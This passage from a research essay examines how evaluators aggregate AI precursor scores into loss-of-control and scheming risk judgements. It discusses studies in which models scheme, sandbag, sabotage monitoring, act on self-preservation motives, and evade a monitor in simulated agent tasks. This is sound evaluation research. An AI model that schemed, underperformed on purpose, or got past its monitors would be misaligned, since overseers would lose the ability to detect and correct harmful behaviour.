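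If copying the weights takes four hours of unaided work, as in the earlier example, the model would appear unable to do it when tested at the lower limit but able at the higher one. On the earlier linear scale, where eight hours or more scores 1, the model's score would rise from 0.25 at 2 hours to 1 at 14 hours. If it scores 0.6 on each of four other abilities, the higher limit would raise the minimum from 0.25 to 0.6 and the mean from 0.53 to 0.68. This is only an illustration, because a model may be better at narrow cyber tasks than at a long theft of its own weights.

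The effect also varies between abilities. AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time they take a person, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. But on a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. A low limit could therefore make autonomous action look like the weakest component only because testing it takes the most tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens, so a limit that was adequate for one generation may be too low for the next.

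AISI recommends reporting how the score changes with the budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Clearing a model under a conjunctive rule requires an upper bound on at least one required ability, so evaluators who rely on the weakest component have the most reason to keep raising the budget on that component until its score levels off. Even then, the score may be too low because of poor tools or deliberate underperformance.

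### How an average can hide a danger

One bad reading usually changes the mean only slightly because each component contributes only a small share. For the same reason, irrelevant components can hide a real danger. Suppose a threat requires three abilities and a model scores 0.9 on each, but the evaluators also include seven abilities that the threat doesn't need, on which the model scores 0.3. The mean is 0.48, so a cut-off of 0.5 would wrongly clear the model.

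The precision of the mean makes this mistake harder to spot. With ten independent tests, the standard error is only 0.016, and further testing would confirm the mean of 0.48, which would still understate the danger. The understatement is worse when one ability is enough to cause harm. A model that scored 0.95 on help with biological weapons and 0.3 on each of nine other abilities would have a mean of 0.365.

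Irrelevant components can also mislead in the other direction, since high scores on abilities the threat doesn't need raise the mean and can cause a false alarm. Irrelevant components distort the minimum even more, because one low score on such an ability is enough to clear a model.

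## How often do the rules disagree about real AI models?

The mean and the minimum rank models the same way when abilities rise together, but can rank them differently when some models are strong where others are weak. How often the rankings differ depends largely on r, the correlation between the abilities, which is 1 when two scores rise together in a perfect linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

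### How correlation limits disagreement

Suppose that evaluators standardise two scores, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a group of models, and that the scores are jointly normal (they follow bell curves together). For a model with scores X and Y, the mean exceeds the minimum by half the distance between them, |X − Y| / 2. The difference X − Y has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r). The average size of a normal variable centred on zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so

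average gap = ½ × √(2(1 − r)) × √(2/π) = √((1 − r)/π)

If every model has the same gap, the ranking doesn't change. The last column below therefore gives the share of randomly chosen pairs of models that the mean and the minimum would rank in opposite orders.

| Correlation | Average gap, in standard deviations | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.56 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 10% |
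| 0.8 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 3% |

(The exact share is (2/π) × [θ − arcsin(sin θ / √2)], where sin θ = √((1 − r)/2).)

Even when two abilities are unrelated, the rules agree on five out of six pairs of models. But the gap between the average and the weakest score grows with the number of abilities. For five equally correlated abilities, it averages about 1.16 × √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.8, that is 0.52, about twice the gap for two abilities.

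### What analyses of benchmark scores find

Benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although Epoch AI's notes on its method swap these two figures. If two abilities were correlated at 0.73, the mean and the minimum would rank roughly 7 per cent of pairs of models differently.

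Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for such correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis this way and calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

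Early studies found different numbers of dimensions. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling), and Ruan and colleagues (2024) used several components. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variation across 591 models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supported a single factor, but some benchmarks were still linked by their content after accounting for that factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict partly to test collections that were not diverse enough to reveal all the relevant abilities.

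Later analyses all find a strong common dimension but disagree on how strong it is. The table compares Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

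| Analysis | Data | Dimensions | Share explained by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 1 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 1 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 open models, 19 parts of one benchmark | 5 | 72% of shared variation |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks from 2023 or later | 1, plus a borderline second | About half |

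These shares are not directly comparable. Kearns's figure leaves out variation specific to a single test, and a first component tends to explain more of the variation when there are fewer tests.

How researchers scale the scores also matters. Kearns argues that his dominant factor is partly a stand-in for model size. His preferred analysis includes size and converts the scores to a logistic scale, on which gains near the top and bottom count for more. This splits the dominant factor into two, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation. But using the logistic scale without size gives almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, so the change of scale seems to account for most of the split.

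These analyses all cover ordinary abilities such as knowledge, mathematics and coding. They don't show how strongly deception, situational awareness and autonomous action are correlated.

### Why frontier models agree less

Many of these correlations come from comparing very different models. A large model from 2025 beats a small one from 2022 at almost everything, which makes any two tests look related. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. When Kearns controlled for model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same explanation for some of the high correlations between tests on which current models differ.

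Evaluators usually compare frontier models, the most capable available, which are much closer together. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.8 because general ability accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in each. Among frontier models, general ability might be only half as spread out, which cuts its variance to a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.2. If the variance specific to each ability stays at 0.2, the new correlation is

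0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5

On the original scale, the average gap between the mean and the minimum is still 0.25. But the models' scores are now closer together, so the same gap leads the two rules to rank about 10 per cent of pairs in opposite orders, instead of 6 per cent.

Krakauer's results for separate periods fit this pattern. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent for the next six months, and 64 per cent after that. The last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that it cannot confirm a second dimension. Measurement error may also explain part of the fall, because it makes up a larger share of the differences between models that are nearly equal.

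He offers another sign of specialisation that is weaker than it looks. After he removed the common component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the average was −0.24. That component weights the five scores almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero. This alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25.

Once the time trend is removed, school arithmetic correlates with coding at 0.90 but with graduate-level science at only 0.47. How often the rules disagree therefore depends on which abilities the threat requires.

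### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI ability on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which in its June 2026 version combined 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assign each model one capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and predict

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

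A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the observed scores, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks.

The index is compensatory, though it isn't a simple average. If a model does better than expected on one benchmark and worse on another, its fitted capability falls in between. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may therefore get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

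Ho and colleagues use a single number to represent a model's abilities for simplicity, but say it cannot capture them fully. Predictions based on this number work fairly well. Across 179 models and 38 benchmarks, they explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But the errors have a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

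Epoch AI found a similar contrast in its component analysis, where the borderline second component separates models that are good at long, tool-using tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five at one end were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was at the other. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the common pattern look stronger than it is.

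Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point difference corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software has persisted across most generations. Its deficit in mathematics may be narrowing, since the mathematics indices of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general indices.

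### Weaknesses that all models share

A high correlation between two abilities means that models scoring higher on one tend to score higher on the other, but a model's two scores can still be far apart. Suppose every model scores 0.4 lower on autonomous action than on situational awareness. The correlation is then 1, and the mean and the minimum rank the models identically. But a model with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 has a mean of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags it under the mean but not under the minimum. Standardising the scores hides the gap between abilities because it sets each ability's average across models to zero.

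Current models share strengths and weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues found that six AI systems varied more across abilities than across model families. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten recent models on three tasks from neuropsychology and found that they generally did better with text than with images. On a test of remembering which boxes had been searched, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 with both images and text.

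Comparisons with people also show uneven profiles. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replaced the index's single capability with four and added groups of people as test-takers. At the end of August 2026, the lab placed the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and still below experts on abstract puzzles. These placements are uncertain because the lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Four of the ten runs of its statistical model also placed some human groups differently.

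A model that is weak in one area is not always weak in others. Among the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on a visual reasoning test had a correlation of only 0.09 with average performance on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

The unevenness may also grow, because developers can most easily use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that harder-to-check tasks may not have improved as quickly.

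### Correlation is not substitution

A strong common factor isn't enough to justify averaging, because it doesn't show that one ability can replace another. The lengths of people's left and right legs are almost perfectly correlated, yet a long left leg doesn't make up for a missing right one. Correlations across a population don't show whether a particular model can still complete a task when it lacks one of the abilities.

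Skill at reading a computer screen and skill at typing commands could be uncorrelated across models, even if one can substitute for the other in a particular job.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, where a developer could neglect one ability while improving the others. Neither explanation implies that a model can do without an ability that a task requires.

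The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tested this more directly by trying different assumptions about how the four abilities combine to produce a benchmark score. Their final version was compensatory. When they instead assumed that a benchmark needed all its abilities at once, the calculation did not reach a stable answer. An intermediate version worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. This is weak evidence that the abilities can substitute for one another, because a calculation can also fail when there is too little data, and the average test-taker had only about six scores.

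Correlation is still useful for checking a suspicious result. If two abilities correlate at 0.8, a model 2 standard deviations above average on one should be about 1.6 above average on the other, give or take 0.6. A score 1 standard deviation below average would be very surprising, so evaluators should look for a faulty test, poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance.

### Propensities may not follow ability

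Abilities tend to rise together because larger models and better training improve many of them at once, but developers deliberately train models to reduce some propensities. A developer might make each new model better at long tasks and less willing to deceive, which would produce a negative correlation between autonomy and deception. At a correlation of −0.5, the mean and the minimum would rank the two models differently in a quarter of all pairs. Propensity can also rise with ability, as it did in the Qwen models that Huang and colleagues tested.

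Researchers have also begun to apply factor analysis to behaviour. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) averages each behavioural feature over a model's recorded runs, then looks for common dimensions across models. It uses varimax rotation, which keeps those dimensions uncorrelated, so it cannot show whether two broad traits tend to rise together. Its scores are also relative to the other models in the sample, so a model could score low on a harmful trait either because it rarely shows the trait or because the other models show it more often.

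## Which rule best predicts harmful behaviour in tests?

To find out which aggregation rule is right, researchers have to combine the precursor scores by each rule and check which result best predicts how often models do something harmful. Correlations between the scores cannot show this. No published study appears to have made this comparison for harmful behaviour. Huang and colleagues come closest, having tested one rule, multiplication, which predicted a large set of simulated harms fairly well.

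### Building the loss-of-control score

Huang and colleagues use 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Ten test for misaligned motives, eight for harm-enabling capabilities and eleven for monitoring evasion. For each motive, one task tests whether the model openly expresses the tendency and another tests whether its choices show it. The second self-preservation task, for example, measures how often the model reverses a previously consistent choice when its survival is threatened.

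The researchers average the tasks within each aspect. With M, C and E for the average aspect scores on motive, capability and evasion, the loss-of-control score is

LoC = M × C × E

A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.45 would score 0.108, the product of the three. Aspects have equal weights within a factor, so each of the three capability aspects counts for a third of C and each of the five motive aspects counts for a fifth of M. For a single scenario, the researchers use one aspect per factor instead of the averages.

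They compared the scores with the behaviour of 13 models in 400 simulated cases. The cases cover four kinds of risk:

- a model changing its own abilities beyond what its operators allow;
- a model undermining other systems that compete with it;
- a model pursuing a hidden aim behind apparently obedient work;
- several models cooperating to get around restrictions.

Each kind has five scenarios, each with 20 cases that differ only in surface details. The models worked as agents with real tools in sealed environments. The monitor, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4.1, reviewed their actions. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful aim and the monitor missed it.

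### How well the score predicted failures

| Comparison | Data points | Correlation with failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Models, averaged over all scenarios | 13 | 0.84 |
| Pairs of one model and one scenario | 260 | 0.57 |
| Self-directed change only | 65 | 0.51 |
| Competition only | 65 | 0.55 |
| Hidden aims only | 65 | 0.62 |
| Cooperation only | 65 | 0.64 |

The correlation of 0.84 means a straight line through the scores accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in failure rates between models. With only 13 models, the approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 0.54 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect. That interval may be too narrow, because it assumes the models are independent and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

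With a correlation of 0.57, the score accounts for about a third of the variation between pairs. Some of the drop is noise, because each pair's failure rate comes from only 20 cases. If the true rate is 30 per cent, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 for an average over all 400 cases. The score for a scenario also uses three aspects instead of 13, so errors in the precursor tests are less likely to cancel out.

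A developer deciding where to add safeguards would want to know which scenarios are most dangerous for a given model. Huang and colleagues report correlations of 0.81 for Kimi-k2.5 and 0.82 for GLM-4.7 across the 20 scenarios, but they chose these two models as representative. They also report that four models had positive correlations within every kind of risk. Each of those correlations uses only five scenarios, so it would have to reach about 0.88 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

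### A low product is not a low probability

The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues describe these scores as below a level that might enable loss of control, but they give no cut-off for that level. The scores look small mainly because each is the product of three fractions. A model with 0.5 on all three factors would score 0.125, and one with 0.55 on all three would score about 0.17.

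The failure rates were higher than the scores. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32 per cent of the cases, although no model scored above 0.17, so the scores should not be read as probabilities. They can still be used to rank models, since dividing every score by ten would leave the correlation at 0.84.

### Would another rule have done as well?

Huang and colleagues chose multiplication because they expect loss of control to require all three factors at once. They report no comparison with a sum, an average or a minimum, and they leave the interactions between factors for later work. The study therefore validates the score but does not show that multiplication is a better rule than these alternatives.

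An average might have predicted failure just as well as the product. Suppose the three factors vary independently across models, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which is enough to produce a range of scores at least as wide as the one reported. The product and the average would then correlate at 0.98. If the product correlates with failure at 0.84, the average could correlate with failure at anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.93. Under the same assumptions, the minimum correlates with the average at only 0.77, so those two rules would be easier to tell apart.

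The definition of failure also favours multiplication, because a test counts as a failure only if the model completes the harmful aim and the monitor misses it. If a model completes the aim in 60 per cent of cases and the monitor misses half of those, the failure rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A score that multiplies evasion by the other factors has the same form. A test in which the model completed the harmful aim in full view would count as a success for control, even if the monitor's report came too late to undo the damage. If a real loss of control could happen openly, evasion would not be necessary and the product would understate the danger.

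Some of the precursor tasks also closely resemble the outcome. Two of the evasion tasks give the model a risky job and a way to defeat the monitor, then measure how often it succeeds in getting past. We would expect those tasks to predict failures in scenarios that also require getting past a monitor. A single evasion aspect might have predicted the failures nearly as well as the whole score, and comparing the score with each of its parts would be an easy check.

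One experiment in the study bears more directly on the rule. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to reduce its strongest misaligned motives, and separately told the monitor which evasion techniques the model was best at.

| Change | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Training against motives | 0.25 |
| Better-informed monitor | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.22 |

If the two effects add, the combined rate should be 0.32 − 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.23. If they multiply, it should be 0.32 × (0.25 / 0.32) × (0.30 / 0.32), or about 0.23. The observed 0.22 fits either rule. Telling the rules apart would take much larger effects. If each change alone halved failures, for example, both together would cut them by three quarters under multiplication but eliminate them under addition.

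The results fit less well with the idea that the same factor is the bottleneck in every case, because then only one of the two changes should have helped. Different cases could still have different bottlenecks. The better monitor seems to have worked unevenly. It cut failures from 0.48 to 0.37 in the competition scenarios and from 0.22 to 0.17 in the cooperation scenarios, but the overall average fell by only 0.02, so failures must have risen elsewhere.

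### What the average within a factor hides

Within the evasion factor, most of the 13 models could tell when someone was monitoring them, but few did much sandbagging or sabotage of the monitoring. The models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage.

If a scenario required both recognising a test and sandbagging in it, the weaker score would be 0.18 and the average about 0.45. The average also treats very different models alike, because raising awareness by 0.2 has the same effect on E as raising sabotage by 0.2. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong situational awareness but rarely acted against the monitor, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was much more inclined to act.

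The two scores are also on different scales. The situational awareness score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The sandbagging score is the drop in a model's accuracy when it has a reason to hide its ability, so a model that normally answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly could not score above 0.7, even if it deliberately answered every question wrong.

The 20 scenarios also use the aspects unequally. Deception is the evasion aspect in eight scenarios, and sandbagging, persuasion and sabotage in four each. None uses situational awareness, which makes up a fifth of E. Pro-AI bias and sycophancy, the motives on which models scored highest, define only two scenarios each. The 0.84 therefore shows that the overall score tracks failures even though it includes aspects that the scenarios rarely or never use.

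### When precursors failed to predict scheming

An earlier study, Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), had a less encouraging result. In scheming, a model deceives or subverts its developers or users in pursuit of a conflicting goal. Apollo Research built tests of two abilities it considered necessary for scheming in May 2024, and published tests of scheming itself in December 2024. The study examined how well results on the first set predicted results on the second across 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model.

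The first ability was reasoning about oneself. In one task, a model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter blocks the word from its output, so the model has to detect this and change the filter. The second was keeping track of what somebody else knows, for example while organising a party without spoiling a surprise. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints as the difficulty rose.

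Apollo Research looked for pairs of cut-offs that could give early warning, such as "no model that averages below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming cut-off was so high that hardly any model could reach it. Many of the useful pairs missed models that exceeded the scheming cut-off despite low precursor scores. Linear predictions of scheming scores from precursor scores were also poor, though the easy versions did better than the hard ones. Apollo Research judged the predictive power to be low to medium, depending on the analysis, and clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

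These results are based on average precursor scores. Using each model's lower score instead would not have reduced the misses at the same cut-off, because the minimum never exceeds the average and so flags only models that the average also flags. It could have reduced false alarms, and it might have predicted better overall with a lower cut-off, but the note doesn't report that comparison.

The most useful finding for this question concerns the order of the scores. If an ability is necessary for scheming, a model should show it at least as often as it schemes. This mostly held for the easy and medium tests, but not for the hard ones. Suppose a model shows the ability in 10 of 100 runs and schemes in 40 of 100. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, which leaves three explanations:

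- The precursor test is too hard. The model has the ability but fails the test for some other reason.
- The scales differ. The test demands more of the ability than scheming does, so 0.10 on one is not below 0.40 on the other in any meaningful sense.
- The precursor is not necessary, and the model can scheme without it.

Apollo Research favours the first explanation, that the precursor tests are too hard. The hard versions often depend on a single unexpected insight, such as suspecting that something is altering one's own output, and even very capable models scored zero. The explanations call for different responses, so evaluators should check which one applies. They can give hints and see whether the precursor score rises sharply, which would suggest the test is too hard. They can also read transcripts of successful scheming to see whether the model used the ability. If it is absent from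 many of them, the precursor is not necessary.

Differences in how inclined models are to scheme may also explain part of the weak prediction. The precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, but the scheming scores had a correlation of only 0.41, and Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests partly measure inclination. A profile containing only abilities cannot predict differences in inclination, whichever rule combines the scores. Huang and colleagues included motives in their profile, which may be one reason it predicted better. Another may be that they built each scenario from the aspects they were measuring, while Apollo Research designed its outcome tests months after the precursor tests.

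### Can the outcome tests be trusted?

A rule can only be validated as well as the harmful behaviour it predicts can be measured. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report in which AISI criticised many scheming studies for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Some researchers, including Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the loss-of-control study, replied that the criticisms apply to only part of the field. But Mindermann also told Transformer that he wished machine learning researchers had more training in rigorous experiment design.

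The missing controls matter for the choice of rule. In at least one example published by Huang and colleagues, the prompt includes an instruction to take the prohibited step, so a model could fail by following it, without any misaligned motive of its own. In such cases, a rule that multiplies by the motive score, M, would underestimate how often models fail, because models with a low M can still fail. Running the same tasks with neutral instructions would show how much of the failure rate comes from the prompt rather than the model.

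### Comparing the rules on new data

Siemsen, Roth and Balasubramanian have already run the comparison that AI evaluators need, in an organisational study of what makes employees share knowledge. They used motivation, opportunity and ability, three factors much like those in the loss-of-control score. Earlier work had multiplied these factors, but a bottleneck model, in which the most limiting factor determines the result, fitted the data better. Knowledge sharing is very different from loss of control, so the result may not apply to AI.

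The fairest way to compare the rules is to fit each one to some of the results, use it to predict the rest, and measure the error. A common measure is the logarithmic loss, which for each case is −ln(p), where p is the probability the rule gave to what happened. A rule that gave the actual result a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so this measure penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

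To test whether a rule works for a new model, researchers have to hold out whole models, and preferably whole families, since a new Qwen model may behave much like other Qwen models. If they hold out random pairs of model and scenario, the rule will have been fitted to data from the same models in other scenarios. The rules also need the same number of fitted parameters. A weighted average with three fitted weights could beat an unweighted product just because its weights were fitted, whether or not a high score on one component can offset a low score on another.

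Researchers could make a first attempt with the existing data by combining the three aspect scores for each of the 260 pairs with a power mean, then choosing the exponent p that best predicts failures in models left out of the fit. A p near 1 would favour averaging, a p near 0 the product, and a strongly negative p the minimum. The pairs suit this test better than the 13 overall scores because the rules disagree only about uneven profiles, and single aspects differ much more than factor averages do. The answer would still depend on the scales of the tests.

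### Item response models

Psychologists have statistical models made for this comparison. Item response theory, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, predicts success from ability, θ, and difficulty. With two abilities, there are two main ways to combine them. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The compensatory version adds the abilities first, and the noncompensatory version multiplies two separate chances:

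compensatory: σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

noncompensatory: σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here d, b₁ and b₂ are difficulties. With all of them at zero, the two versions treat uneven abilities very differently.

| Abilities | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a separate team at Monash University, applied both versions to AI models in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave 11 open models 1,040 planning problems, varied how much reasoning the models were allowed, and compared the two versions' predictions on held-out answers.

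| Statistical model | Loss on held-out answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.3571 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 0.3528 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, noncompensatory | 0.3249 | 86.1% |

The noncompensatory version did best, although the improvement is modest. Its loss corresponds to a typical probability of 0.72 for the actual answer, instead of 0.70. The Monash team interpret one ability as working out what an individual action does and the other as surveying which situations are reachable. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but not the second. The team conclude that strength in one cannot fully offset weakness in the other.

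That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. In the compensatory version they used, the two abilities are simply added, and θ₁ + θ₂ is just one number. It is the one-ability model with extra parameters, so it could hardly have done much better. A fair rival would let each problem weight the abilities differently, as in the standard formula given in *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025):

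σ(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + β)

The weights α₁ and α₂ and the constant β vary by problem. This version still lets one ability offset the other, but it can also represent a problem that depends almost entirely on one ability. Until someone tests it on the same answers, the results are good evidence that there are two abilities but only suggestive evidence that they combine like a product.

The Monash team also cite the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises each extra parameter, more heavily for larger samples. Their published values imply a sample size of nine, although the study had more than 20 combinations of model and reasoning condition and many thousands of answers. With a sample size of ten or more, the criterion would favour the one-ability model. The held-out predictions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this criterion.

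### "All skills required" and "any skill suffices"

Cognitive diagnosis models, another tool from educational testing, treat each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks. Researchers first make a table showing which skills each question involves. *Learning Latent and Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2021) describes the main versions. In DINA, a question requires all its skills. In DINO, any one of them is enough, and in G-DINA, each combination of skills can have its own effect.

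Each version allows for lucky guesses and mistakes. Suppose a question involves three skills, and test-takers who meet the rule's condition answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, while others guess correctly 10 per cent of the time. For an AI model with two of the three skills, DINA predicts 10 per cent and DINO predicts 90 per cent. An additive version that weights each skill equally predicts about 63 per cent. Researchers can fit G-DINA and see which simpler version the result most resembles.

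Researchers studying AI models have mostly chosen the rule in advance. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) applied DINA to 2,765 language models and 903 difficult mathematics problems, which they grouped into 28 skills. They chose the conjunctive rule because solving such multi-step problems usually requires several skills together. This assumption is sensible for mathematics, but the resulting skill profiles cannot be evidence for the rule, because they were estimated by assuming it.

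The conjunctive rule has not always fitted human data best. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) compares six versions on the answers of 536 people, and an additive one fitted best. In *LLM4CD* (2025), the conjunctive model DINA predicted students' answers less well than a model with several continuous abilities on all four datasets. But a model with one continuous ability also outperformed DINA on all four, so DINA probably did worse because it reduces each skill to yes or no, which discards information about how strong the skill is.

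A third approach is to let a computer learn the rule. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimated 100 skills for 3,811 language models from their answers to 9,523 questions. They combined the skills with a small neural network, restricted only so that a higher skill can never lower the predicted chance of success. The network could learn something close to an average for one question and a bottleneck for another. Researchers could find out which it had learned by lowering one skill at a time and checking whether high scores on the others make up for it.

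Comparing the rules would not be very informative for most of the questions, which involve 1.5 skills on average, because all the rules give the same prediction when a question involves only one skill. Precursor studies also need tasks that clearly require several abilities at once.

Arda and colleagues' results also show that a high overall correlation, like the 0.84, can hide errors on individual tests. Their method's predictions of models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the actual scores, and a rival method's had 0.993. On the mathematics benchmark alone, their method scored 0.977 and the rival 0.852, and on a test of following instructions the figures were 0.966 and 0.718. The rival's errors on different benchmarks had cancelled out in the total. An aggregation rule could likewise predict average failure rates well but be wrong about particular scenarios, so researchers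 should compare rules within each kind of scenario as well as overall.

### Testing whether a precursor is necessary

All of these methods measure how well a rule predicts results in general. Necessary condition analysis, a method from management research, tests only whether high outcomes ever occur without a given component. Researchers plot the component on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If the component is necessary, the upper left corner, where the outcome is high and the component is low, should be empty. They draw a ceiling line along the edge of the empty area and use the size of that area to measure how strongly the component limits the outcome.

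A precursor can be necessary for harmful behaviour and still correlate only weakly with it. For example, every model that often schemes might have high situational awareness, while many models with high awareness never scheme. The strength of the correlation is therefore not enough to decide whether a precursor belongs in a conjunctive rule.

The method does not seem to have been used by name in AI precursor testing, but Apollo Research did something similar when it looked for pairs of cut-offs with no misses. Apollo had difficulty with trivial pairs, and others using the method can have the same problem, because a corner of the plot can be empty simply for lack of data. Suppose that 5 of 22 models score high on scheming, 8 score low on a precursor, and the two scores are unrelated. The chance that none of the 5 is among the 8 is still about 8 per cent. With several precursors and many possible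 cut-offs, some corners will almost certainly be empty by chance, so researchers should choose the cut-offs beforehand, based on the threat model.

One clear exception is more informative than finding no exceptions. If a model repeatedly completes the harmful task without a supposedly necessary ability, then that ability is not necessary for that task. However, the model may only appear to lack the ability because the precursor test is too hard.

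## How do evaluators turn a profile into a decision?

Developers and outside evaluators rarely publish a formula for turning test scores into a release decision, but many reason in a similar way. They consider each threat separately and act if a model could carry out any one of them. For each threat, they look for a required ability that the model lacks, and experts judge whether the test results are low enough to show that the ability is missing. Averages appear mainly in public rankings of models.

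### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how developers might build one for scheming. They split the probability of an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

P(outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(outcome, if it schemes)

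The factors roughly match the means, motive and opportunity that a detective looks for, although the last factor also includes the model's ability to do damage. Each factor after the first is defined given that the earlier conditions hold, so the product is exact even if the factors are related.

Balesni and colleagues expected any actual numbers to be badly calibrated and used the formula mainly to organise the arguments. They also thought the science of alignment too immature to show that a capable model would not scheme. A cautious developer therefore has to set the middle factor to 1 and rely on one of three arguments:

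- the model cannot scheme (scheming inability);
- the model could not cause unacceptable harm even if nobody tried to stop it (harm inability);
- safeguards would stop it (harm control).

One successful argument is enough, because the product can be no larger than its smallest factor. A second argument can lower the limit further. If a model has at most a 5 per cent chance of being able to scheme, and would succeed at most 20 per cent of the time if it did, the limit is 1 per cent. But the 20 per cent has to hold for a model that can scheme although its tests suggested it couldn't. Tests that missed one ability may have missed others, so the evidence for harm inability is weakest in the case where the developer needs it.

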